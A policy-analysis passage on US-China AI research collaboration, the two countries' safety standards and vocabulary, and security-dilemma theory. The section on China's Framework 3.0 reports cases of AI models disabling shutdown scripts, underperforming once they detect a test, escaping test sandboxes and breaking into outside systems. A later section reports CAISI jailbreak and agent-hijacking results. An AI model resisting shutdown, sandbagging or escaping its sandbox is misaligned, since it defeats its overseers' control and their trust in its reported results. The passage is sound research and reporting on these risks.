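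In machine learning, the US-China share was only about 8 percent, and Americans worked more with Britain and with Germany. International collaboration overall also dropped sharply in that subfield. Li and colleagues looked at every pair of co-authors on each paper and found that only 5 percent linked researchers in different countries. They suspect that worsening US-China relations are partly responsible.

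Missing data may better explain the drop in international papers. In the same years, the share of machine learning papers with an author from industry fell to 11.4 percent, which is hard to believe given how much Google and other companies publish in this subfield. If the database often failed to record where machine learning authors worked, it would undercount both international and industry papers. The study's list of highly cited papers gives no institution for the 2019 paper on PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine learning tools. Until someone fills these gaps, the drop is weak evidence that politics has reduced collaboration.

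### Politics, growth and migration

The growth of China's domestic research explains much of the fall in the share of joint papers. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that papers by Chinese institutions alone rose from about 464,000 in 2018 to 1.08 million in 2025, while China's total output rose from about 604,000 to 1.31 million. By subtraction, papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, an increase of more than 60 percent, but their share of Chinese output fell from about 23 percent to 18 percent.

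Wagner found that the international share of Chinese papers fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar fields, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other fields with little military use. Research security rules are meant to stop sensitive work from reaching a rival state, so they would be expected to cause larger declines in the more sensitive fields. Wagner's explanation is that scientists put up with the extra trouble when a foreign partner is valuable enough, and let less useful partnerships go.

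This is reassuring about Chinese science as a whole, but less so about ties with the United States, because Wagner counted partners from all countries together. If a computer scientist in Shanghai stops working with a colleague in California and starts working with one in Singapore, the international share stays the same. Gallo and colleagues found Singapore growing closer to China, which is consistent with that possibility. Wagner also points out that publication records don't include partnerships that people were too nervous to start, and that the figures cannot measure the effect of any particular policy.

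Scientists may also have changed how they describe their work. Wagner compared several thousand computer science abstracts from before and after 2018. In those with a Chinese author, the term "facial recognition" disappeared and "jamming" became half as common, although it became almost five times as common worldwide. "Agriculture" became about 17 times as common in the Chinese group, compared with four times worldwide. But terms with possible military uses, taken together, rose faster in Chinese papers than elsewhere, largely because of research on drones. Wagner calls the sample preliminary. If authors are choosing safer words, anyone who finds papers by searching for keywords could wrongly conclude that the research itself has changed.

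Joint papers depend heavily on people who have lived in both countries. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) compares AI scientists who published in one country and then moved to the other with scientists who had not moved but were at a similar career stage, with similar numbers of papers and citations. Among scientists in China, those who had moved from the United States had American co-authors on 54 percent of their later papers, compared with less than 3 percent for those who had not moved. Among scientists in the United States, those who had moved from China had Chinese co-authors on 42 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for those who had not moved.

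These ties last. Ten years after moving to China, scientists still had American co-authors on about 36 percent of their papers, down from 57 percent just after the move. Among scientists who moved to the United States, the share of papers with Chinese co-authors rose from 45 to 51 percent over the same period.

The number of joint papers partly reflects decisions people made years earlier to move between the two countries. The number of Chinese students in the United States has recently fallen, so fewer scientists will probably return to China with American friends in later years. Joint papers could hold steady through the 2020s and then decline, even if neither government adds another restriction. People who move may also have already been more inclined to work across borders, so keeping one more student would probably add fewer joint papers than these percentages suggest.

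### Whether joint papers are better

AlShebli and colleagues also asked whether joint papers have more influence. They assigned each of about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory. They then matched papers that involved both countries with papers from the same year that had the same number of authors and the same last-author institution, but no co-author from the other country. They compared the citations the two groups received in the two years after publication.

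Chinese-led papers with American co-authors got more citations throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors got no more citations in the first decade, but got significantly more in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. Joint papers also appeared more often at the five top AI conferences, where reviewers cannot see who the authors are.

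Papers with foreign partners kept their advantage when the researchers compared papers with the same last author. This weakens the objection that better scientists attract foreign partners and would have written better papers anyway, though a laboratory head might still save the best projects for foreign partners.

A joint paper also has readers in two countries from the start, which could raise its citations. AlShebli and colleagues checked for this by excluding citations from the country that led the paper, and the citation advantage remained. But for an American-led paper, this check still includes citations from the Chinese co-author's colleagues in China, so some of the advantage may come from reaching more people. That reach would itself be useful to the two safety communities, because a finding that researchers in both countries read is more likely to become common knowledge.

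A paper counts as a US-China collaboration only if its last author is in one of the two countries, so the data miss some contact between American and Chinese researchers on projects led from elsewhere. For example, a paper with one author in Beijing and another in Boston isn't counted if its last author is a professor in London.

### Joint work on safety

Much less is known about AI safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the risks of working together, but it also charts which countries American safety researchers' foreign co-authors came from. China overtook Britain as the largest source in 2017 and stayed ahead. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

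American safety researchers work with Chinese colleagues more than with those of any other foreign country, so the two communities do have contact. But most research in the field involves no foreign partner, so even the largest partner may appear on only a small share of papers. For example, if 80 percent of a country's papers had no foreign author and China had a third of the rest, Chinese researchers would appear on fewer than 7 percent of all its papers. The chart counts a paper once for each foreign country involved, so a paper by authors in the United States, China and Britain appears twice.

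Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their chart ends before most of today's safety institutes existed and before the recent surge in safety research. The 60 percent rise in Chinese safety papers that Concordia AI reported suggests how quickly figures for the share of joint papers can become outdated. If the number of joint papers had stayed level during that rise, their share of the Chinese total would have fallen by more than a third without any partnerships ending.

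In research on bias in AI, a field close to AI safety, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers with American authors and 60 with Chinese authors. China's share is smallest in general work on what fairness means, at 1.5 percent, and larger in more technical areas. Joint safety research could be similarly uneven. American and Chinese researchers might often write together about making models robust to attack but hardly ever about when a company should refuse to release a model, and a single total for "AI safety" would hide that difference.

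### What co-authorship leaves out

There is a good argument for using joint papers to measure contact between researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of two groups of AI researchers, uses co-authorship rather than citations on the grounds that it is the most direct sign that people have engaged with each other's research. Co-authors have to agree on a method and on what their results mean, whereas anyone can cite a paper after reading only its summary. But the method can miss brief contact. To keep its network manageable, the study dropped every author with only one paper, which left about 22 percent of the authors. In a study of the United States and China, the same filter would exclude a Chinese engineer whose only paper was written with Americans.

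A bigger gap in publication data is companies' unpublished work. The people who decide whether a new model is safe enough to release may publish nothing, so their tests and arguments would not appear in a database of papers. The data also omit informal contact, though an hour over dinner at a conference could teach an American more about how a Beijing laboratory works than a year of exchanging drafts on image recognition.

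Some joint papers involve little contact between the two communities. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and a paper by its staff and colleagues at the company's American headquarters can count as international collaboration even though they all have the same employer. A scientist with posts in Beijing and Boston can produce a US-China paper alone. Kitajima and Okamura treat a person with posts in two countries as a channel through which knowledge flows both ways. This is reasonable, since such a person may understand both places well, but it doesn't require two groups to learn to work together.

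People also learn by reading, and citations suggest that this learning is lopsided, although people don't cite everything they read. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers all fields, finds that Chinese researchers have a much stronger tendency to cite American work than the reverse, and that Americans have almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. Gallo and colleagues add citations in both directions together, so their measure cannot show this imbalance. Chinese researchers may cite famous American papers partly for prestige. But if citations are even a rough guide to reading, Americans know less about Chinese research than Chinese researchers know about American research, and the American side would lose more if personal contact ended.

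The most serious limit of publication data is that they don't show what co-authors believe about each other's countries. Two engineers can spend a year making a model faster without discussing whether their governments would slow down after an accident. To learn whether collaboration makes researchers better informed, someone would have to put the same factual questions about the other country, such as how many of its leading companies publish safety results, to researchers with and without co-authors there, and check the answers. Those who chose to collaborate might already have known more, so it would be best to question them both before and after they work together.

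## Comparing the two countries' safety standards and vocabulary

Anyone can download the two countries' AI safety standards, even without contacts in the other country. China's latest framework includes many of the dangers that worry American laboratories, such as models that deceive their testers. The two countries differ more over where to set limits, who does the testing and what to publish. Some of their most important terms also have no exact equivalent in the other language.

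### What the Chinese texts cover

On September 14, 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, written under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework lists ways a model might act outside its makers' intentions: taking system privileges without permission, getting around safeguards, deceiving evaluators, hiding its abilities or refusing users' instructions.

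The committee illustrates this with cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and some deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. In the preface, the committee adds that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better ones, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control the result.

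The 2025 edition was more speculative. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes a passage from it in which the committee imagined a future AI that becomes self-aware, copies itself and competes with people for control. A year later, the committee could describe behavior that laboratories had already seen. One of the cases it described resembles a July 2026 incident, mentioned in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If the committee had that incident in mind, news of an American accident reached a Chinese standard in about two months, without the need for a personal contact at OpenAI.

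Framework 3.0 is guidance. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that they apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A provider may need a security assessment and a regulatory filing before launch, and officials can inspect its training data and algorithms. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The Measures also require output to reflect "core socialist values". Releasing a model's weights may not count as offering a service, so the rules are poorly suited to China's many open models.

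Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a voluntary framework for frontier risks, the Chinese text that most resembles an American company's safety policy. The laboratory sets "red lines" and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings of dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports the laboratory's tests of models for cyberattack skills, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Its researchers had also tested earlier for biological and chemical risks and for collusion.

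### What the American texts cover

No federal law sets safety standards for frontier models, so American companies write most of the detailed ones themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of them American and none Chinese. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and the company must add new protections.

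Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has levels for a model's ability to do machine learning research, and for its stealth and awareness of its own situation, which it would need to fool its testers. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 update as an improvement, but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment and answers to few outsiders.

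The US government tests models only with the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

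President Trump's order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory license. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to qualify, and that the process for measuring a model's capability is classified.

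State law is stricter about disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the largest developers of these models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require a model to pass any test before release. New York has passed a similar law.

### The standards side by side

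| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Deception, escape, self-improvement and cyberattacks, but also illegal content, threats to ideology and foreign export controls | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, AI that does AI research |
| Thresholds | TC260 grades risk by use, intelligence and scale; Shanghai AI Laboratory has red and yellow lines | Companies set capability levels; California counts training operations; the NSA has a classified measure |
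| Who tests | Developers and outside testers, with regulators able to inspect | Developers, and CAISI if the company agrees |
| When | Before public launch and afterwards; during training only as guidance | During development inside companies; up to 30 days before release for the government |
| What is published | Standards, often in English too, but few companies' test results | Company frameworks, model reports and CAISI's findings on Chinese models |

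Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The texts support him on the risks of losing control of AI, which Framework 3.0 discusses much as an American laboratory would.

But the Chinese committee's list is much longer. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, identifies items missing from American documents, including content that threatens state ideology, the loss of cultural diversity, and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. The committee also classes foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI, in the same chapter as false answers and leaked data. It accuses "certain countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services.

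An American official will recognize this complaint as an attack on U.S. chip policy and may wrongly dismiss the whole document as propaganda. Its pages on deception and escape are specific and technically sound. The complaint also has some basis in engineering, because a hospital whose AI system suddenly loses its software updates has a safety problem, whoever caused it.

A difference that could matter more is that American companies set thresholds mainly by what a model can do, while the Chinese committee also considers where people use it and how many of them do. A modest model that helps to run a power grid might get a high Chinese grade without coming near an American threshold. A model that can design a pathogen would immediately alarm an American tester, but having few users could lower its Chinese grade. The two systems have complementary strengths, so an expert who looks only for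 the familiar kind of threshold may wrongly conclude that the other country has none.

Neither government gives an independent evaluator a right to continuous access while a company trains a model, although Framework 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training and American companies promise to do so. Dario Amodei has proposed such evaluators for American laboratories. The Chinese regulator's powers apply only when a company offers a service to the public, and the US government gets early access only when a company plans to release a model. A model that a company keeps for its own engineers could therefore avoid both forms of oversight.

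What each country publishes about AI safety gives the other a reason for suspicion. SemiAnalysis and Concordia AI both found that many Chinese models come out without published safety results. American companies publish more, but the US government conducts its early tests under confidentiality rules. Meanwhile, Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. A reader in Beijing therefore sees an American agency publicize the flaws in Chinese models while keeping private much of what it learns about American ones.

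### Terms that translate badly

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In American AI policy, "safety" usually refers to harm that a system might cause, and "security" to protection against attackers or rival states. A Chinese reader therefore sees nothing odd in a cybersecurity committee writing the national framework on AI safety, while an American may assume that the cybersecurity officials have taken over someone else's subject.

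Translation makes the problem worse. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that China is committed to "the bottom line of security" and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". An American might associate the first phrase with espionage and the second with engineering, but the equivalent phrases in the Chinese text of Framework 3.0 both use the same word, *anquan*.

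Translation from English into Chinese also loses information. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal a sharper focus on crime and national security, but the two names are identical when translated literally into Chinese.

The Trump administration has added a difficulty by using "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. Researchers normally reserve the word for a system far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Lawyers describe the Treasury Department's October 2026 investment proposal as covering "Super Intelligence", although it would apply to Chinese companies with very weak AI systems. Readers in Beijing could take a literal translation of this routine investment rule to mean that superhuman machines already exist. The reverse mistake may be more dangerous. If an American scientist warns Chinese officials about superintelligence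 in the researchers' sense, the officials may think the warning is about ordinary chatbots.

"Frontier model" has no fixed meaning in the United States, where California defines it by a number of computing operations and the NSA uses a secret test. Some Chinese scholars distrust the phrase. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Tsinghua researcher Dong (2025) argues that it draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and the only ones able to control it. Dong says that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. Chinese researchers can't all share this view, since Shanghai AI Laboratory put "Frontier AI" in the English title of its own framework.

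### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries

Some experts have tried to deal with the language problem directly. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, the two institutions had met 14 times by June 2026, and each side had produced three reports on terminology.

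The participants worked through their vocabulary term by term, as the two countries' nuclear experts had done before them. The American and Chinese teams wrote separate glossaries so that each could see what the other meant, without trying to agree on a single definition of each term. The Americans published the first version of theirs, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, described in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each then defined nine of them.

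The entries for "loss of control" show why the work is useful, because the two countries define the term differently. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. Li proposed that an AI system is out of control when it fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The American definition covers only the second case, in which people can't direct or oversee a system, for example because it deceives them or improves itself.

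Li's entry also counts terrorists using a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as a kind of loss of control. American experts would call this misuse. If a chatbot gave a terrorist a working recipe for a nerve agent on request, its makers could still shut it down, so in American terms they would not have lost control of it. Under Li's entry, however, this could be a loss of control over dangerous knowledge. If the two governments promised to warn each other whenever they lost control of an AI system, China might expect a warning about the chatbot, and the United States might see no reason to send one.

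Li also borrows two tests of a state's control over an armed group from international law. The looser test, overall control, requires the state to help plan and organize the group's operations as a whole. The stricter test, effective control, requires it to have ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying both to AI systems by analogy. A company could then have overall control of an AI agent without effective control of everything it does. The American entry doesn't make this distinction.

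Brookings warns that the definitions in its glossary are not official. The glossary also has no entry for "safety", "security", "frontier model" or "superintelligence", the terms most likely to cause misunderstanding.

Americans also disagree among themselves. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" appears in SB 53, a Senate bill and several companies' policies, but policymakers share no practical understanding of it. They differ even more over "catastrophic risk". The Brookings glossary defines it as an event that permanently harms at least 20 percent of a country's people (about 68 million in the United States) or disables half of its infrastructure or livable environment. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A Chinese expert who learned the term from the glossary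 would badly misread a California company's report.

### How one model can pass and fail

Suppose a Chinese reviewer and an American reviewer each ask a Chinese company's chatbot the same 100 questions in Chinese about Taiwan, the 1989 protests and similar subjects. It gives the official line or declines to answer 96 times. The Chinese reviewer, who is checking for illegal content, counts those 96 answers as correct and passes the chatbot. The American reviewer, who is checking for accuracy, marks 60 of them as misleading and fails it. The reviewers agree on what the chatbot said, but no model could satisfy them both, because one penalizes answers that the other requires.

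The reviewers then test whether the chatbot helps with crimes. The Chinese reviewer makes 100 plainly worded requests, and the chatbot refuses 97. The American adds a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the chatbot helps with 94. The chatbot has again passed one test and failed the other, but this time the results are compatible, because its safeguards stop careless users but not determined ones. A better version could pass both tests.

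Someone who sees only the final grades could easily misjudge the other country. A reader in Washington may take two failures as proof that Chinese companies and regulators don't care about safety. An engineer in Beijing who sees Taiwan on the American scorecard may decide that the whole evaluation is political and also dismiss the jailbreak result, which the company most needs to know about.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 also combined security tests with political content. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those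 built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to the same announcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in the announcement, called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the results showed that "American AI dominates".

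The jailbreak result is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but much weaker evidence that the company was indifferent to safety. A company that cared as much as its competitors could get the same score if it had less money and fewer safety staff. Lutnick's comments don't make the measurements wrong, but they gave Chinese readers an easy reason to ignore the results.

A later CAISI evaluation helps to interpret the political scores. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, reports how a Moonshot AI model answered politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and with even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A company trying to persuade foreigners would want the opposite pattern, so these figures look more like the result of Chinese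 censorship law, or of training on Chinese text that censors had already shaped.

The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only cyberattack skills. The testers published no political score, and NIST described the results in technical language. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Chinese engineers would find a report like this harder to dismiss. But the testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full abilities, so the results can't show how much more readily Kimi K3 helps an attacker than the public versions of those models do.

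The Chinese replies that have drawn the most attention are about American proposals to slow AI development, not CAISI's scores, but they show how Chinese officials and state media may interpret American safety work. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily saying that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, complained of fearmongering and confrontation.

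Chinese officials also treat American models as a threat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. CAISI is interested in the cyberattack skills of Chinese models because of much the same worry, though an American could take Chen's warning for propaganda.

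### Comparing standards without merging them

Some of these differences come from law and values, and closer contact would not remove them. The Chinese government can require an assessment before a company launches a chatbot and treats political content as a matter of *anquan*. In the United States, the First Amendment would block most attempts to make chatbots repeat an official view, and the June order rules out compulsory approval. Chinese companies that censor their models and American companies that release theirs without seeking approval are both obeying the law, and neither practice shows how carefully a company checked whether its model could help to make a weapon.

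Dong goes further and argues that a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and that countries should try different systems and learn from one another. This is sensible advice for political content but riskier for jailbreaks, because a company could excuse almost any bad result as a difference in national standards. Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

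MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), two American policy analysts, suggest separating the technical questions from the political ones. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they propose that the governments exchange testing methods for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to adopt the other's rules or offer anything in return. For the imaginary chatbot, the reviewers would leave out Taiwan, agree on one jailbreak to test and check whether their scores matched.

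The capabilities of American and Chinese models can already be compared fairly well. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 trailed the leading models by 3 to 6 months, while CAISI estimated eight. The Chinese company and the American agency have opposite incentives, yet their estimates differed by only a few months, partly because both can run the same public benchmarks. Safety testers have fewer shared tests and often keep the most dangerous questions secret.

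The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 to develop common approaches to testing, and it gives government testers from member countries a regular place to compare methods. China was not a founding member. Chinese testers can read what the members publish, but they miss the discussions in which testers decide how to score a partial refusal, or whether an answer that is dangerous in English is equally dangerous in Chinese.

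## Theories of how less contact leads to misjudgment, and when it does not

A tester who misses a meeting about how to score a chatbot's answers loses some information, but that alone does not make anyone hostile. Theories from political science and economics explain how such losses could lead to wrong beliefs and dangerous decisions. They also cover cases in which better information would change nothing. In one well-known model of an AI race, knowing more about a rival makes disaster more likely.

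### Spirals and deterrence

The best-known account of how states misread each other is *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (2017; first published in 1976), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis contrasted two ways a conflict can grow.

In the spiral model, neither country wants to attack the other. Each takes steps to protect itself, the other sees those steps as a threat and responds in kind, and the first takes that response as proof of hostility. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching summary, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, attributes the spiral to one mistake, in which a government punishes its rival in the hope of better behavior, gets worse behavior, and concludes that the punishment was too mild. This can bring two countries with minor differences to the edge of war.

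In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession to a rival that really is aggressive. The rival takes this as a sign that threats work and demands more. When the government finally decides to stand firm, the rival doesn't believe it will and goes too far.

Suppose the United States tightens its limits on chips and China responds by spending more on military AI. If China is acting out of fear, easing the limits might calm it, while keeping them would make things worse. But if China wanted military AI all along, keeping the limits is the better policy, because easing them would only give it better chips.

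Officials often can't tell which situation they are in, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss (Jervis 2001, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*). If behavior alone showed which it was, governments would presumably recognize a spiral and try to escape it. Even historians with access to the archives still disagree about 1914. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, therefore describes the dispute between supporters of the two models as mainly a disagreement about what a particular state wants.

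Governments have tried asking rivals about their intentions, but an aggressor would also claim to be peaceful. Even reading a rival's private messages might not help, because a rival that knew about the spying could write false ones. The same problem limits what AI safety talks can do. A Chinese scientist who says over dinner that Beijing takes the risks seriously may be sincere, but could say so just as easily if it were untrue.

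A worsening quarrel also doesn't prove that either side has misunderstood the other. Jervis gives the example of the United States and Japan in the 1930s, whose escalating threats mostly revealed that they wanted incompatible things in China.

The MIT summary lists questions that help a government choose between firmness and conciliation, including whether a concession adds to the rival's power. Advanced chips add to it because a country can use them to train military systems. A method for checking whether a model deceives its users adds much less, so a government that is unsure about its rival can share the method more safely than the chips. This fits Jervis's advice to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

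### The security dilemma in AI

Spirals arise from the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Window bars protect a house without threatening anyone else, but a navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also attack another country's.

Leaders who don't notice the dilemma make it worse. They know their own intentions are peaceful, assume the rival knows this too, and so take any objection as evidence that the rival has aggressive aims. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". An American who thinks chip controls are obviously aimed only at weapons could make the same mistake and take Chinese complaints as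 evidence that China wants the chips for weapons.

Much of what each country does about AI looks defensive to itself but threatening to the other. Research on keeping a powerful model under control protects people everywhere, but it may also make AI more useful to soldiers, because no army wants a weapon it can't control. Tests of whether a model can break into a power grid also produce a list of ways to do it.

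Secrecy is just as ambiguous, because a company that locks up its model weights to keep them from thieves and terrorists looks the same from abroad as one that is hiding a lead. China's reported travel rule may exist to stop foreign firms from hiring its engineers, but an American could easily conclude that the engineers know something alarming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

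Export limits are a less clear case of misreading. American officials see them as protection against a rival's military, and Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold China back. Both views can be right, since the limits are meant to slow Chinese progress. More contact might convince Chinese officials that the Americans are acting out of fear, but China would still have fewer chips.

The dilemma eases when a state can protect itself in ways that plainly can't hurt anyone else, such as by building forts. Diplomats between the world wars argued over which weapons were defensive, and some gave up. Jervis thinks they could have made progress, because some weapons are clearly offensive or defensive even if others are hard to classify. In AI, repairs to hospital software and an agreed way to warn each other of accidents are clearly defensive. A frontier model is hard to classify because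 it can find software flaws both for people who want to fix them and for people who want to exploit them. An outsider would have to know what its makers intend, which benchmark scores don't reveal.

Without such knowledge, people tend to expect the worst. Schaub (2009) writes in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* that during the Cold War, American estimates of an adversary's intentions combined analysis of its capabilities with worst-case scenarios. Jervis suspects that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are more dramatic than friendly ones. A chip ban makes headlines in both countries, but few people outside the field notice when a Chinese committee adds deception to its list of AI risks.

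The opposite error has also been catastrophic. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Understanding the rival matters even to a government that prefers threats to concessions, because threats tend to misfire when leaders don't know how the other side sees the world, as Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception*.

Reassurance can't resolve some rivalries. In what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, both sides might give up expansion in exchange for safety, but neither can get safety on terms the other could accept. For instance, each might feel safe only with the larger army. The rivalry over AI may be like this. If the Chinese government felt safe only when it was level or ahead, it would have to reject Amodei's plan for a slowdown that keeps the American lead.

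Well-informed individuals may also have little influence. Drawing on experience in the Obama-era Pentagon, Jackson argues in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* that the security bureaucracies in both capitals reward hawks because nobody wants to seem weak. Jackson recommends that American officials consider how each new restriction will affect China's view of their intentions, but doubts that either government's aims are purely defensive. Trying to understand the other side may not be enough either. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) reports a survey experiment on domestic issues in which people who tried to work out why others felt threatened often got it wrong.

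### How a blurred signal changes a decision

Poor contact could change a decision even if everyone reasons perfectly, as an example with invented numbers shows. An American company has a risky new model. It starts out 50 percent sure that its Chinese rival is careful, and it will hold the model back if it is more than 60 percent sure. Careful developers publish a convincing safety test 80 percent of the time, and careless ones 20 percent of the time.

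Imagine 100 such rivals, half of them careful. Forty careful developers and 10 careless ones publish a convincing test, so 40 of the 50 that publish are careful. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the same answer:

P(careful | test) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

After seeing a test, the company is 80 percent sure and holds its model back.

Now suppose that contact is poor. The Americans can't ask how the rival ran its test, and they often mistake a thorough test for a superficial one or the reverse. Tests by 55 percent of careful developers look convincing to them, as do tests by 45 percent of careless ones. Seeing a convincing test now raises their belief that the rival is careful to only 55 percent, so they release the model.

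The Americans' 55 percent estimate is well calibrated, but they still do worse than they would with the clear signal. A 60 percent threshold makes sense if, for example, the company gains 2 points when both sides hold back and loses 3 when it holds back alone. With the clear signal, it would hold back against 50 of the 100 rivals and gain 50 points (40 × 2 − 10 × 3). With the blurred signal, it never holds back, because 55 percent is below the threshold, and so it gains nothing.

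The blur changes the Americans' decision only if they misjudge at least a third of the tests. Turning 80 and 20 into 55 and 45 means misjudging about 42 percent of them, which is little better than tossing a coin. If they misjudged 20 percent of the tests, a test would still raise their belief to 68 percent and they would still hold back. An error rate of a third or more seems unlikely for a published test of an open model, which anyone can repeat, but quite possible for a company's private decision about whether a model was safe to release.

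Several weak signals can also replace a strong one. Three blurred reports in a row would bring the company to 65 percent if they were independent, but three news stories based on the same press release would count as only one report.

Poor contact can also leave a company too trusting. If the company had started out 70 percent sure that its rival was careful, seeing no test would have reduced its belief to 37 percent with the clear signal, but only to 66 percent with the blurred one. With the blurred signal, it would therefore keep holding back, even though its rival might be careless. The evidence can change the company's decision if its starting belief is between about 27 and 86 percent with the clear signal, but only between 55 and 65 percent with the blurred one.

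People also misjudge developers when they don't know what is normal in the other country. Suppose that only 10 percent of careful Chinese developers and 2 percent of careless ones publish safety tests. If an American thinks a Chinese developer is 50 percent likely to be careful, finding no published test should lower that estimate to 48 percent. If the American assumes instead that 80 percent of careful developers and 20 percent of careless ones publish, the estimate will fall to 20 percent. Someone who read that Chinese companies had published safety results for 3.6 percent of their models could easily make this mistake. A conversation with a few Chinese engineers about why companies don't publish could correct it.

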